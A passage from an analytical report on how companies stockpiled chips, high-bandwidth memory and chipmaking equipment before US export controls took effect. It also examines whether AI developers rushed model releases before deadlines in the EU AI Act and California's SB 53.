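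Full factories were probably only part of the reason. Yu blamed the rule, saying that manufacturers had accepted orders only until 15 May. Gizchina's *Huawei Kirin 9000 squeezes TSMC’s 5nm production capacity* describes TSMC as fully loaded in the second half of 2020. However, Gizchina's *TSMC will still take charge of Kirin 1020 SoC* reports that only the lines for TSMC's 7-nanometre generation of chips were full, and that those for the newer 5-nanometre generation were running at half capacity. Neither report is strong evidence, but together they suggest that Huawei couldn't get more 7-nanometre chips such as Tiangang at short notice because the lines were full, while the cut-off date limited its supply of the newest phone processors.

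TSMC had little reason to make an exception for Huawei. Frumusanu (2020) reported in *TSMC Confirms Halt to Huawei Shipments In September* that TSMC expected other customers to take over Huawei's capacity, and they did. China's share of TSMC's revenue fell from 22% in the last quarter of 2019 to 6% a year later, according to Zhu (2021), yet total revenue grew by 14%, so revenue from everywhere else must have grown by about 37%.

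According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei later obtained more than 2.9 million AI dies from TSMC in breach of export controls, but it was evading a rule already in force rather than acting in anticipation of a new one.

### Memory before the end of 2024

In August 2024 the press reported that Huawei, Baidu and some Chinese start-ups were stockpiling Samsung's HBM because they expected US controls. According to Asia Business Daily's *Huawei, Baidu and Other Chinese Companies Stockpile Samsung Electronics HBM*, which relayed the report, a source said that the companies had started buying early in the year and that China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM sales in the first half. The US government was expected to announce the controls before the end of August but did not do so until 2 December, which gave buyers three more months.

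An investment director told the same reporters that Chinese companies also turned to Samsung because American AI companies had already booked the output of other memory makers. The Chinese companies needed memory for the chips they were already making, whether or not a ban was coming.

Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of HBM to China between the announcement and 31 December, when exporters had to comply, which is more than ordinary demand can explain. They put Samsung's total direct shipments to China at 11.4 million stacks, and shipments from all suppliers and routes at 13 million. Grunewald and Akula value the 7 million stacks at over $1 billion, or at least $143 each.

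These figures imply that Samsung supplied only 4.4 million stacks outside that month. Even if it shipped all of them between January and November 2024, it averaged 400,000 a month, and December's shipments were more than 17 times that. Huawei could not have used so much memory quickly. Patel and colleagues expected it to make 653,000 Ascend 910C chips in all of 2025, which would require about 5.2 million stacks.

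Samsung also had more reason than TSMC had in 2020 to sell before the restriction applied, an incentive like that of the oil owners in the green paradox. It had struggled to meet Nvidia's requirements for HBM, and Patel and colleagues say it sold to Chinese customers because it had failed to get its HBM into Western AI chips.

Patel and colleagues blame the long public build-up to the rule for the size of the rush. Grunewald and Akula agree, and count nine months of signals before the announcement. They say Chinese companies bought 6 million stacks from Samsung in those nine months, on top of the 7 million in December. Patel and colleagues give a lower figure of 4.4 million for Samsung's own shipments outside December, and attribute the rest of the 13 million to other suppliers or other routes. Some of those routes may have involved evasion. After the ban, Taiwanese companies reportedly sent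 HBM to China attached to simple chips from which buyers could remove it.

The nine months probably mattered more than the last 29 days. Memory makers can't produce millions of extra stacks in four weeks, so Samsung must already have had most of the 7 million in storage or in production. If Samsung had been given the same 29 days to comply but no earlier warning, it might still have shipped its unsold stock, though it would have had less reason to build up stock for Chinese buyers beforehand.

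### Checking the estimate of 7 million

Patel and colleagues present the 7 million as their own estimate and give no calculation with it. They also describe the period in two ways, saying first that Samsung shipped the 7 million in the "1-month gap" and then that it exported as much as possible "in that one quarter". If the figure covers October to December, the monthly rate was a third as high, and some of the shipments came before the announcement.

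Samsung's accounts offer a partial test. Its HBM revenue in the last quarter of 2024 was 1.9 times that of the quarter before, according to Hwang (2025), in *삼성전자 4분기 반도체 영업익 2.9조…1분기 실적 개선 제한적*, a Korean report on the company's results. The increase may not reflect a rush, because Samsung said it had supplied more HBM3E, its newest kind, to makers of AI chips and to data centres, while Huawei's chips used the older HBM2E. Revenue was also slightly below Samsung's forecast, whereas an unexpected $1 billion of sales in December should have pushed it above.

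The estimate could still be right. Samsung may have planned for the Chinese sales, since it had access to the same news as its customers, or weak sales to other companies may have offset them. Samsung disclosed only the growth rate of its HBM revenue, so outsiders can't tell how much of the increase a rush could explain. A $1 billion surge could account for all of it only if HBM revenue in the previous quarter was about $1.1 billion. If that revenue was much higher, most of the growth must have come from other sales.

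Samsung warned in January 2025 that its HBM sales would be limited for a time. The Edge Malaysia's *Samsung warns of slow AI chip sales in 1Q* (2025) reports that the company attributed this to the US controls and to customers waiting for an improved product. It also cites analysts' estimates that China accounted for about 20% of Samsung's HBM sales, compared with 30% in the August report. The warning is weak evidence of an earlier rush, as is the fall in Nvidia's Chinese sales after October 2023.

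Trade figures are hard to interpret. Silicon UK's *South Korea Sees China Chip Exports Slump* reports that South Korea's chip exports to China were 22.5% lower in January 2025 than a year before, and 31.8% lower in February, and attributes the fall mainly to the HBM controls. The two declines total about $3.5 billion. At $143 a stack, 400,000 HBM stacks a month would be worth only $57 million, so losing those sales could explain very little of the fall, even if the price were several times higher. Weak demand for ordinary memory and competition from cheap Chinese products, both of which Samsung was complaining about at the time, are more likely causes.

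According to KED Global, exports of a narrower category of packages that includes HBM from the plants of SK Hynix, Samsung's main rival, fell by 29.8% between December 2024 and January 2025, or by 19.3% after adjusting for working days. But these figures cover exports to every country, and SK Hynix mainly supplied Nvidia. Data on exports of these packages from Samsung's plants to China would be a much better test. If the estimate is right, those exports should have jumped by about $1 billion in December and been almost zero from February.

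So far, several kinds of evidence support the claim that there was a rush before the deadline, but the figure of 7 million comes from only one research firm. Grunewald and Akula repeat the figure and add a value, but this does not make it more certain.

### Machines and the lag between allies

Most advanced chipmaking machines come from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. If only one of these countries restricts exports, Chinese chipmakers can often buy from the other two, but they may have to do so quickly if they expect those countries to follow. The US government introduced broad controls on chipmaking equipment in October 2022. Comparable controls took effect in Japan in July 2023 and in the Netherlands in September 2023.

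According to Patel and colleagues, other countries' matching controls often come six months after the American ones, or never. In the meantime, Chinese companies can order several years' worth of equipment, and Japanese makers earn more from these sales because buyers pay extra for fast delivery. The extra payment is good evidence that buyers are rushing, since a chipmaker that was only replacing an American supplier would have less reason to pay for speed.

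In its December 2024 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security set the same compliance date, 31 December, for many of its new equipment controls as for memory, so American companies also had 29 days to ship equipment. The rule applied to foreign machines too if they contained a chip made with American technology, as nearly all machines from outside China do. But it exempted companies from Japan, the Netherlands and some other countries with similar export controls, so their customers had no deadline, though one might come later.

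It is hard to tell how much of the buying was anticipatory. Grunewald and Akula report that Tokyo Electron, a large Japanese equipment maker, gets 45% of its revenue from China, and Patel and colleagues put the share well above 40% for many key suppliers. These shares show how much revenue the suppliers could lose to controls, but they don't establish that there was a rush, because a share can also be high when Chinese companies are building many factories or customers elsewhere are buying less. A rush would appear as a rise in Chinese orders after each American rule, followed by a drop once the allies' controls applied.

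Chinese factories were growing fast. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, 27% more than in 2023 and up from almost nothing in 2022. They also expected SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, to expand its most advanced production from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. Companies with such plans need a lot of equipment anyway, but fear of controls may have made them buy it a year or two sooner.

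CXMT is a clearer case of stockpiling. In 2024 the memory maker expected the US government to put it on the Entity List and bought years' worth of tools, according to Patel and colleagues. The government added 140 names to the list that December, but CXMT wasn't among them. Grunewald and Akula attribute this to Japanese lobbying on behalf of Tokyo Electron. The US government instead put CXMT on a narrower list, which only stops the US military from doing business with it.

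CXMT had therefore prepared for a restriction that didn't come. Its early purchases would be a net addition to its equipment only if the US government listed it later. According to one analysis that Grunewald and Akula cite, CXMT has enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027.

Chinese chipmakers had stockpiled American supplies before. WITA's *China Chipmakers Speed Up Effort to Cut Reliance on US Supplies*, an earlier article from Nikkei Asian Review, reported that they held several years' worth of some supplies from companies such as Applied Materials, an American equipment maker, and were testing production lines without American machines. A stockpile can keep a factory running until engineers make the substitutes good enough.

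According to Grunewald and Akula, in February 2026 Dutch and Japanese companies could still sell China older models of immersion lithography machines, which print fine patterns through a thin layer of water. Chinese chipmakers can use them to make more advanced dies by printing a layer in several steps, although this is slower and produces more defects. The export controls also didn't cover equipment for hybrid bonding, a way of joining memory dies that future generations of HBM will probably need. Grunewald and Akula want governments to close both gaps, and chipmakers who expect that to happen have a reason to buy the equipment now.

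The US government has backed away from some stricter measures. In May 2025 the press reported that it was again considering adding CXMT to the Entity List, but it seems to have shelved the idea for diplomatic reasons. In November 2025 it suspended, for one year, a rule that would have extended the Entity List to listed companies' majority-owned subsidiaries. Those subsidiaries could then buy equipment legally for a year, and they knew when the rule might return.

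## How long a stockpile lasts and what it changes

After a restriction takes effect, a company can keep producing from its stockpile until one of the parts it needs runs out. The HBM that Chinese companies bought before 31 December 2024 is the best example, because researchers have estimated both how much there was and how fast Huawei used it.

### How many processors the memory could supply

Each of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors uses eight stacks. Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks, which is enough for about 1.6 million processors. Samsung reportedly shipped 7 million stacks in the last month, enough for 875,000 processors.

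Both figures are upper limits, because some processors fail when the packager joins the memory to the dies. Epoch AI assumes that 80% work, which lowers the figures to 1.3 million and 700,000. It also assumes that Huawei received 80% of the memory. From this it estimated how much Huawei had left at the start of 2026:

| Step | Stacks (million) |
|---|---|
| China's stock before the control applied | 13.0 |
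| Huawei's share | 10.4 |
| Used for 300,000 Ascend 910Bs, at four stacks each | −1.5 |
| Used for 610,000 Ascend 910Cs, at eight stacks each | −6.1 |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 |

The amounts used include stacks lost in packaging. After similar losses, the remaining 2.8 million would supply about 280,000 more 910Cs.

Epoch AI starts from the same 13 million stacks as Patel and colleagues, so its result doesn't confirm the size of the stock. Huawei's output is also uncertain. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* lists several estimates of how many AI chips Huawei would make in 2025, including 200,000 by the US Commerce Department and 300,000 to 400,000 by people familiar with Huawei's plans. Patel and colleagues expected 805,000. If Huawei had made only 200,000 910Cs, it would have used about 2 million stacks instead of 6.1 million and started 2026 with about 6.9 million. A stock that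 large is hard to reconcile with the shortage that followed, so either Huawei made more processors than the low estimates suggest or it had fewer than 13 million stacks to begin with.

McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers found the 910C to be 60% as good as Nvidia's H100. By that measure, 875,000 910Cs equal about 525,000 H100s. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total compute at the equivalent of roughly 2.8 million H100s, so the last month of memory shipments could supply memory for processors equal to about a fifth of that. ChinaTalk is confident in its total only to within an order of magnitude.

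### What happened in 2026

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues forecast that China would run out of foreign HBM by the end of that year. Without smuggling, they expected Huawei's output to fall from 805,000 processors in 2025 to about 300,000 in 2026. Huawei's own view seems to have been similar. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025) relays a March 2025 CSIS report that the company internally expected its memory to last for a year of production.

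The stock probably lasted some months longer than that. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei still had about a quarter of its share at the end of 2025, or about 40% if smuggled memory met some of that year's needs. It expects Huawei to use up the rest during 2026.

Total output didn't fall either. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million processors in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025:

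| Processor | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that is not HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Remaining stock, including what smuggling saved in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The forecast went wrong mainly because half of these processors don't use HBM. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory but thought it unsuitable for leading models. The 950PR's memory holds as much data as the 910C's but moves it half as fast. Huawei therefore designed the 950PR to process users' prompts, the stage of running a model that depends most on calculation, and kept its scarce HBM for processors that also have to generate answers quickly.

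Output of processors with HBM is about 750,000 in 2026, slightly less than in 2025. Patel and colleagues were therefore right that HBM would limit production, though they expected the limit to come sooner and be more severe.

Even 750,000 may be too high, because it relies on 240,000 processors with Chinese HBM. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) relayed a late-October Reuters report that CXMT expected to begin limited production of HBM3E, an advanced type of HBM, within two months. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reports that it had already begun making small quantities. But in late November, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet. Epoch AI allows five months from starting a memory wafer to finishing a processor, so wafers started in November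 will not become processors until about April 2027.

Prices also point to a shortage. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reports that a broker in Shenzhen said the price of one unit of HBM3E had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. It also reports that Huawei asked some customers to find their own memory. These prices don't prove that the stockpile is gone, because HBM is scarce worldwide and most of the stockpile was an older type.

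### The scarcest part

Huawei had more dies than it could turn into processors because it didn't have enough HBM. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to produce enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, besides the dies Huawei already held from TSMC.

A part can also become useless when the product it goes into changes. Most of the stockpiled memory stacks hold 16 gigabytes each, according to Epoch AI, but Huawei's 950DT needs four stacks of at least 24 gigabytes each. Huawei therefore has to keep making the older 910C to use the remaining stacks. Each 910C needs two large dies, and Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's supply from TSMC to run out by about mid-2026. Huawei may then have to wait for SMIC to make large dies before it can use the last of the memory. Large dies are harder to make without defects than the smaller ones in the 950 series.

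### Huawei's phone chips after September 2020

Huawei had already faced a cutoff in September 2020, when TSMC stopped supplying it. Huawei reportedly had about 10 million Kirin 9000s, its best phone processor, which one telecoms expert thought would last half a year. Richardson, of the research firm Counterpoint, pointed out that this estimate assumed Huawei had all the other parts for the phones, which he called "no small task".

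In *'A real uphill battle'* (Chan, 2020), the analyst Paul Triolo forecast that Huawei would run out of advanced phone chips early in 2021. He cited an estimate that it could make only 50 million phones that year, compared with more than 250 million a year at its peak. He expected the chips for base stations to last longer because Huawei made fewer of them.

Huawei did not release a new flagship phone with a Chinese-made main processor until August 2023, when it launched the Mate 60 Pro with a chip from SMIC. A half-year stock therefore covered about a sixth of the gap. The control was not the only cause of Huawei's lost phone sales, because the company had already lost many foreign customers when Google's apps disappeared from its phones.

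### How fast a fixed stock falls behind

A stored chip keeps its original performance, but competitors are buying better ones. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers Nvidia's data-centre chips from the mid-2000s to 2025. Speed at the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took 3.3 to 3.4 years to double. Release prices doubled about every five years.

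If a quantity doubles every D years, a chip that was the best available t years ago reaches 2^(−t/D) of today's level:

| Age of stock | Speed | Memory bandwidth | Speed per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 62% | 81% | 71% |
| 2 years | 38% | 66% | 50% |
| 3 years | 23% | 54% | 35% |

By these trends, a stockpile of finished chips loses more than a third of its relative speed in a year, while stockpiled memory loses about a fifth of its relative bandwidth. Memory was therefore better to stockpile than processors, as long as Huawei could keep getting dies.

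A stored chip can rise in price even as newer chips outperform it, as old A100 servers did in China. A 910C board cost about 90,000 yuan at the start of 2026 and more than 110,000 by September, according to TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026).

### Gained and denied supply

A simple ratio shows how much of a restriction's effect a stockpile cancelled:

R(t) = G / D(t).

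G is the quantity buyers gained by stocking up before the deadline. D(t) is the quantity the restriction denied them over the period t after the deadline, which is what they would have obtained without the restriction minus what they still obtained from new supplies. R is G divided by D(t), so an R of 1 means the stockpile replaced everything lost over that period. If the restriction denies the same quantity each year, doubling the period halves R.

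Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei would have made 1.175 million processors in 2025 and over 5 million in 2026 if it could have paired every available die with HBM. By their figures, without the stockpile it would have had almost no HBM in 2025, and enough Chinese HBM for about 300,000 processors in 2026. The control therefore denied Huawei enough HBM for about 1.2 million processors in 2025 and 4.7 million in 2026. Using Huawei's actual 2025 output to calculate D would be wrong, because that output came largely from the stockpile, which G already counts.

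The table also gives the ratio for the Kirin 9000 and Nvidia's H20. The H20 ratio uses the earlier estimate of $1.1 billion in extra Chinese purchases before the April 2025 control and Nvidia's estimate of lost sales.

| Stock | Gained | Period after the deadline | Denied | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM shipped in the last month | 875,000 processors | 3 months | 0.29 million | 3.0 |
| HBM shipped in the last month | 875,000 processors | 1 year | 1.2 million | 0.74 |
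| HBM shipped in the last month | 875,000 processors | 2 years | 5.9 million | 0.15 |
| All 13 million stacks of HBM | 1.6 million processors | 1 year | 1.2 million | 1.4 |
| All 13 million stacks of HBM | 1.6 million processors | 2 years | 5.9 million | 0.28 |
| Kirin 9000 | 10 million chips | 1 year | 20 million | 0.5 |
| Kirin 9000 | 10 million chips | 3 years | 60 million | 0.17 |
| H20 | $1.1 billion | 3.5 months | $10.5 billion | 0.10 |

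For memory, the answer depends on the period chosen. The last month's shipments equaled three times what the control had denied after three months, but less than a sixth of what it had denied after two years. Counting the whole stock raises the total from 875,000 processors' worth to 1.6 million, but Huawei's needs were growing so fast that this would have met them in full for about 13 months rather than about nine. The 1.6 million figure also overstates G, since Chinese companies would have bought some of that memory without any threat of a control.

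The estimate for 2026 is the weakest input. Five million processors would need 40 million stacks, which Huawei might not have been able to buy in a worldwide shortage even without a control. If Huawei could have made only 2 million processors, the two-year ratio for the last month's shipments would be 0.30 instead of 0.15.

Smuggling also reduces the amount of hardware that a control keeps out of China. Epoch AI roughly estimates that enough HBM for about 150,000 processors was smuggled in 2025, and subtracting it would raise the one-year ratio from 0.74 to 0.85. A ratio for all of China's AI compute would have to subtract smuggled finished chips too. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China.

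### What a year's delay is worth

Processors in 2025 and 2026 count equally in the ratio, although the earlier ones may be worth more to a developer trying to keep up. McGuire reports that the computing power used to train a leading model has grown by a factor of 4.2 each year since 2018. At that rate, chips that are sufficient for a leading training run one year can supply less than a quarter of the computing power needed for one a year later.

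If each processor is weighted by its share of a leading run, the 4.7 million denied in 2026 are equivalent to 1.1 million in 2025. The two-year ratio for the last month's shipments then rises from 0.15 to 0.38. The stockpile still replaces well under half of what the control denied, but more than a simple count of chips suggests.

A year of supply is also long compared with the American lead over China in AI, which CSIS thought in March 2025 might be less than one or two years, according to TrendForce's summary. A control that starts to work a year late could miss much of the period in which that lead matters, particularly if an early model helps its developer build the next one. Having the chips a year sooner matters less if Chinese developers can catch up later by copying published methods.

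Chips also help less with training when they are spread out. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* notes that China's domestic chips are divided among many developers and often defective, which makes large training runs difficult. DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run on Ascend processors, even with help from Huawei's engineers. The stockpile may therefore have helped more with running models than with training them.

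### Whether the time went into domestic supply

Chinese companies made progress while the stockpile lasted, but not enough to replace it. Popa reports that only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E chips are usable, compared with around 70% at the South Korean market leader, SK Hynix. If 25% are usable, CXMT has to make 2.8 times as many chips as SK Hynix to get the same number of working ones. In tests, CXMT's memory performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation, and it will probably cost more than comparable foreign memory.

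Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will raise its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 by 2028. CXMT can pay for some of this itself because a general memory shortage has sharply increased its profits, according to *CXMT cashes in on the DRAM shortage* (Wang, 2026). It would probably have expanded even without the stockpile, since those profits didn't come from it and, as Patel and colleagues point out, China wanted to make its own chips before the United States imposed any controls.

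Extra time seems to have helped Huawei more with dies. TSMC's dies kept Huawei in production during 2024 and 2025 while SMIC increased its output, and Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to stop being the bottleneck by the end of 2025. McGuire doubts that SMIC had caught up, because the processors Huawei planned for 2026 were less powerful than the 910C. But Huawei obtained the TSMC dies by evasion, so they provide little evidence about the effect of advance notice.

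The memory stockpile may also have helped Huawei improve its software, which is much less developed than Nvidia's. With several hundred thousand more Ascend chips in use, Chinese developers could find faults for Huawei to fix. Epoch AI thinks this process could eventually make the software competitive but says it has only begun.

### Defeat or delay

One argument is that stockpiling defeated the memory control. Huawei's output rose from about 500,000 processors in 2024 to 800,000 in 2025 and perhaps 1.5 million in 2026. The stockpile kept production going until Huawei had a processor that could use slower memory and CXMT was close to making its own HBM. On this view, the control came too late to stop Huawei and gave China another reason to build its own industry. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* is more moderate, saying that controls can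 "at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts, not stop them".

Patel and colleagues argue that the controls are working, even though they blame the advance signals for the stockpile. Huawei's estimated output in 2026 is less than a third of what they say it could have produced with enough memory. McGuire estimates that, even on generous assumptions about its production, Huawei would make about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Epoch AI's later estimate for 2026 is just under 4%.

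Comparing Huawei with Nvidia is poor evidence about stockpiling, because Huawei also lacks access to TSMC and the best chipmaking machines and would be far behind even with unlimited memory. Huawei's rising output is weak evidence that the control failed, because demand was growing and Huawei would have produced much more if it could. A better test is how long Huawei could avoid the shortage. Epoch AI estimates that its memory stockpile lasted between one and two years.

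Under Epoch AI's assumptions, Huawei's share of the 7 million stacks shipped in the last month was enough for 560,000 910Cs, nearly a year's output at the 2025 rate. Without those shipments, China would still have had the other 6 million stacks in its stockpile, but Huawei would have used up its share earlier, before the end of 2025.

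## Releasing AI models before new rules apply

There is no well-documented case of a developer hurrying to release a model before a new rule applied. The European Union's AI Act does give companies a reason to try, because it is more lenient towards products already on the market than towards new ones.

### What an early release gains in Europe

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Since 2 August 2025, it has required companies that supply general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to publish a summary of their training data, among other duties. If a model was on the EU market before that date, its supplier has until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*.

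Releasing a model one day before the cut-off date rather than on it formally delayed these duties by two years. But the European Commission has been able to enforce them, including with fines, only since 2 August 2026, so an early release avoids at most one year of possible penalties.

Models also go out of date quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) describes GPT-5.2 as a separate model rather than a modification of an earlier one. GPT-5.2 would therefore have had to comply even if GPT-5 had come out in time for the exemption.

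Older models keep one lasting advantage. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the Commission's draft and final guidelines, a company doesn't have to retrain an older model if that isn't feasible. It must still disclose and justify any missing information.

The Act has stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or AI that performs a safety function in a medical device. If a company puts such a system on the market before the cut-off date, the rules don't apply to it unless its design later changes significantly. The cut-off date was originally 2 August 2026. Nine days before then, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment that postponed the high-risk duties and the cut-off date with them.

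| Product | Cut-off date before the amendment | Cut-off date now | What an earlier release gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | Until 2 August 2027 to comply |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | Exemption until the design changes significantly |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2028 | Exemption until the design changes significantly |
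| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video | None | 2 August 2026 | Until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output as artificial |

High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, regardless of when they were released. The Act's bans also cover existing products. For instance, a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent began to apply to both old and new systems on 2 December 2026.

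According to the amendment, a company also qualifies for the high-risk exemption if it lawfully puts just one unit of a system on the market in time, and it can then go on selling identical units. A software company could therefore secure an exemption for unlimited future sales with one early customer, whereas someone stockpiling chips has to pay for each one.

In return, the company has to leave the design largely as it is, which is a serious drawback in a field that changes fast. A hiring tool built on another company's language model may need a newer model within a year or two, and replacing it could count as a significant change.

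### Warnings of a rush to market

Critics of the postponement saw this incentive before the EU adopted the delay. Soares (2026) reported in April 2026, in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, a warning from Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament. He said companies would have a reason to release high-risk systems early, especially the riskiest ones, because those carry the most obligations. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, expected some companies to push risky systems onto the market to save the cost of complying.

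Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, said that a hiring system released before December 2027, for example, "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely" if its maker doesn't alter it substantially.

They are right about the incentive, but nobody can yet tell whether companies will act on it, because the new cut-off dates are still at least a year away. Companies have much more time to respond than chip buyers had. The amendment was published more than 16 months before December 2027, which is long enough to develop and sell a new hiring tool, whereas exporters of high-bandwidth memory had 29 days.

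Companies may also doubt that the dates will hold, which weakens the incentive to release models early. Duball (2025) reported in *Navigate 2025* that Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, thought a pause of the EU AI Act was likely. A code of practice for general-purpose models was late, and companies didn't know exactly what they would have to do. The rules for those models still applied on time in August 2025.

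### Releases around two deadlines

If developers had rushed, major releases should have bunched before the cut-off date and thinned out after it. The table lists prominent releases in the six weeks on either side of the EU's date in August 2025 and of 1 January 2026, when SB 53, California's law on the most advanced models, took effect.

| Deadline | Six weeks before | Six weeks after |
|---|---|---|
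| EU, 2 August 2025 | Grok 4 (9 July), Kimi K2 (11 July), Qwen3-Coder (22 July), GLM-4.5 (28 July), Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (1 August) | gpt-oss (5 August), Claude Opus 4.1 (5 August), GPT-5 (7 August), DeepSeek-V3.1 (21 August) |
| California, 1 January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 (24 November), DeepSeek-V3.2 (1 December), Mistral Large 3 (2 December), GPT-5.2 (11 December), Gemini 3 Flash (17 December) | Kimi K2.5 (27 January), Claude Opus 4.6 (5 February), GPT-5.3-Codex (5 February) |

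AI developers showed no sign of rushing to release models before the EU's cut-off date. GPT-5, the most anticipated model of that summer, came out less than a week after the cut-off, as did Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's free model gpt-oss. Either these models weren't ready or the exemption wasn't worth the effort of finishing them a few days sooner. Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think the day before the cut-off, but this was a slower, more thorough mode of a model it had released months earlier.

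On 1 August 2025, VasuGPT's newsletter article *Why Is OpenAI Rushing GPT-5?* (2025) predicted that OpenAI would very likely release GPT-5 before 2 August because of the AI Act. It also attributed the busy summer to companies like Google and OpenAI trying to beat that deadline. The prediction about GPT-5 was wrong, and the article cited no company statement or document.

Most of the July releases in the table came from Chinese developers competing with one another and with American companies. Willison (2025), a programmer who follows new models closely, wondered whether OpenAI had delayed gpt-oss to make sure it was clearly better than these Chinese models. If so, competition delayed the release past the EU's date, even though the exemption gave OpenAI a reason to release sooner.

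The releases before California's deadline look somewhat bunched, but developers had little to gain from releasing models before it. SB 53 requires them to publish a report on safety and other matters when they release a new frontier model, and the leading companies already published similar documents. Large developers also have to publish a general safety framework, and releasing any one model early doesn't exempt them.

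The holiday season and competition explain the bunching of releases better than SB 53 does. Companies often release models before the winter holidays. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), a study of share prices, dates the release of Google's Gemini 2.0 to 11 December 2024, exactly a year before GPT-5.2 and before SB 53 existed. In early December 2025, according to press reports, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT after Google's Gemini 3 did well.

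Counting releases is a weak test of whether developers rushed. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026, or about four a month. If releases came at random at that rate, about one month in twenty would have eight or more. Developers could therefore have rushed out two or three models without making the monthly count look unusual. Companies also respond to each other's releases, which produces more clusters than random timing would and makes a rush even harder to detect.

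### How to tell a rule from a rival

Because a rule applies in one place, to certain products and from a certain date, a developer trying to beat an EU deadline would bring forward its European launch in particular and release models the rule doesn't cover on schedule. Rivalry between developers affects every market at once and can lead them to release models close together at any time of year. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, for instance, came out on the same day, five weeks after SB 53 took effect.

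The gap between a model's American and European launches would therefore be a better measure than the number of releases. If developers are rushing, the gap should shrink before a cut-off date and widen after it. GovAI's data could help, since the institute collected them to find out how often developers delay or withhold models in the EU and Britain, and how often regulation is the reason.

Training-data summaries are another possible source, because the EU's form has a field for the date a model enters the EU market. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) lists 14 July 2026, six days after the launch elsewhere. xAI wrote the summary on 8 July, so this was a planned date that may have changed. The model was unavailable in the EU at launch, and cloudmagazin (2026) attributed this to xAI's duties under the AI Act, so the Act seems to have delayed this release.

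A company's internal schedule would be the most direct evidence that it rushed a release to avoid a rule, particularly if it showed that the company moved a launch earlier soon after the rule became known. Evidence that the company cut short its safety tests would also help. But a developer that rushed would have good reason to keep both private, so the lack of such evidence is only a weak sign that nobody did.

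Public documents that mention the AI Act are mostly about complying with it. Mojica-Hanke (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing AI models, and found few explicit references to the Act. The model descriptions that mentioned it mainly claimed compliance or made users responsible for complying, and some claimed that the Act did not apply because the model wasn't general-purpose.

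### Waiting for enforcement

Developers seem to have responded more to the start of enforcement than to the start of the duties. In December 2025, four months after the rules for general-purpose models began to apply, Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that no developer of a prominent new model had published a meaningful summary of its training data. OpenAI's first summary for GPT-5.2 is dated 30 July 2026, more than seven months after the model's release and three days before the Commission could impose fines. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July.

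AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a research project that collects the summaries, listed 46 models that still lacked one. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reported in late August that the EU's AI Office had not yet pursued any company for misconduct, although it could now demand information and access to models.

Rushing may be hard to find mainly because a developer loses little by waiting if it can release a model after a rule applies and delay complying until enforcement starts. It may lose more by releasing an unfinished model that compares badly with a rival's. The incentive to rush would be stronger if regulators enforced a rule from the first day, or if the rule blocked a release altogether.

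### China's rules of August 2023

China's rules on generative AI are an earlier case. They cover services that produce text, images and other content for the public. The government published a draft in April 2023 and the final text on 13 July, and the rules took effect on 15 August. Companies had about four months' notice from the draft and 33 days from the final text.

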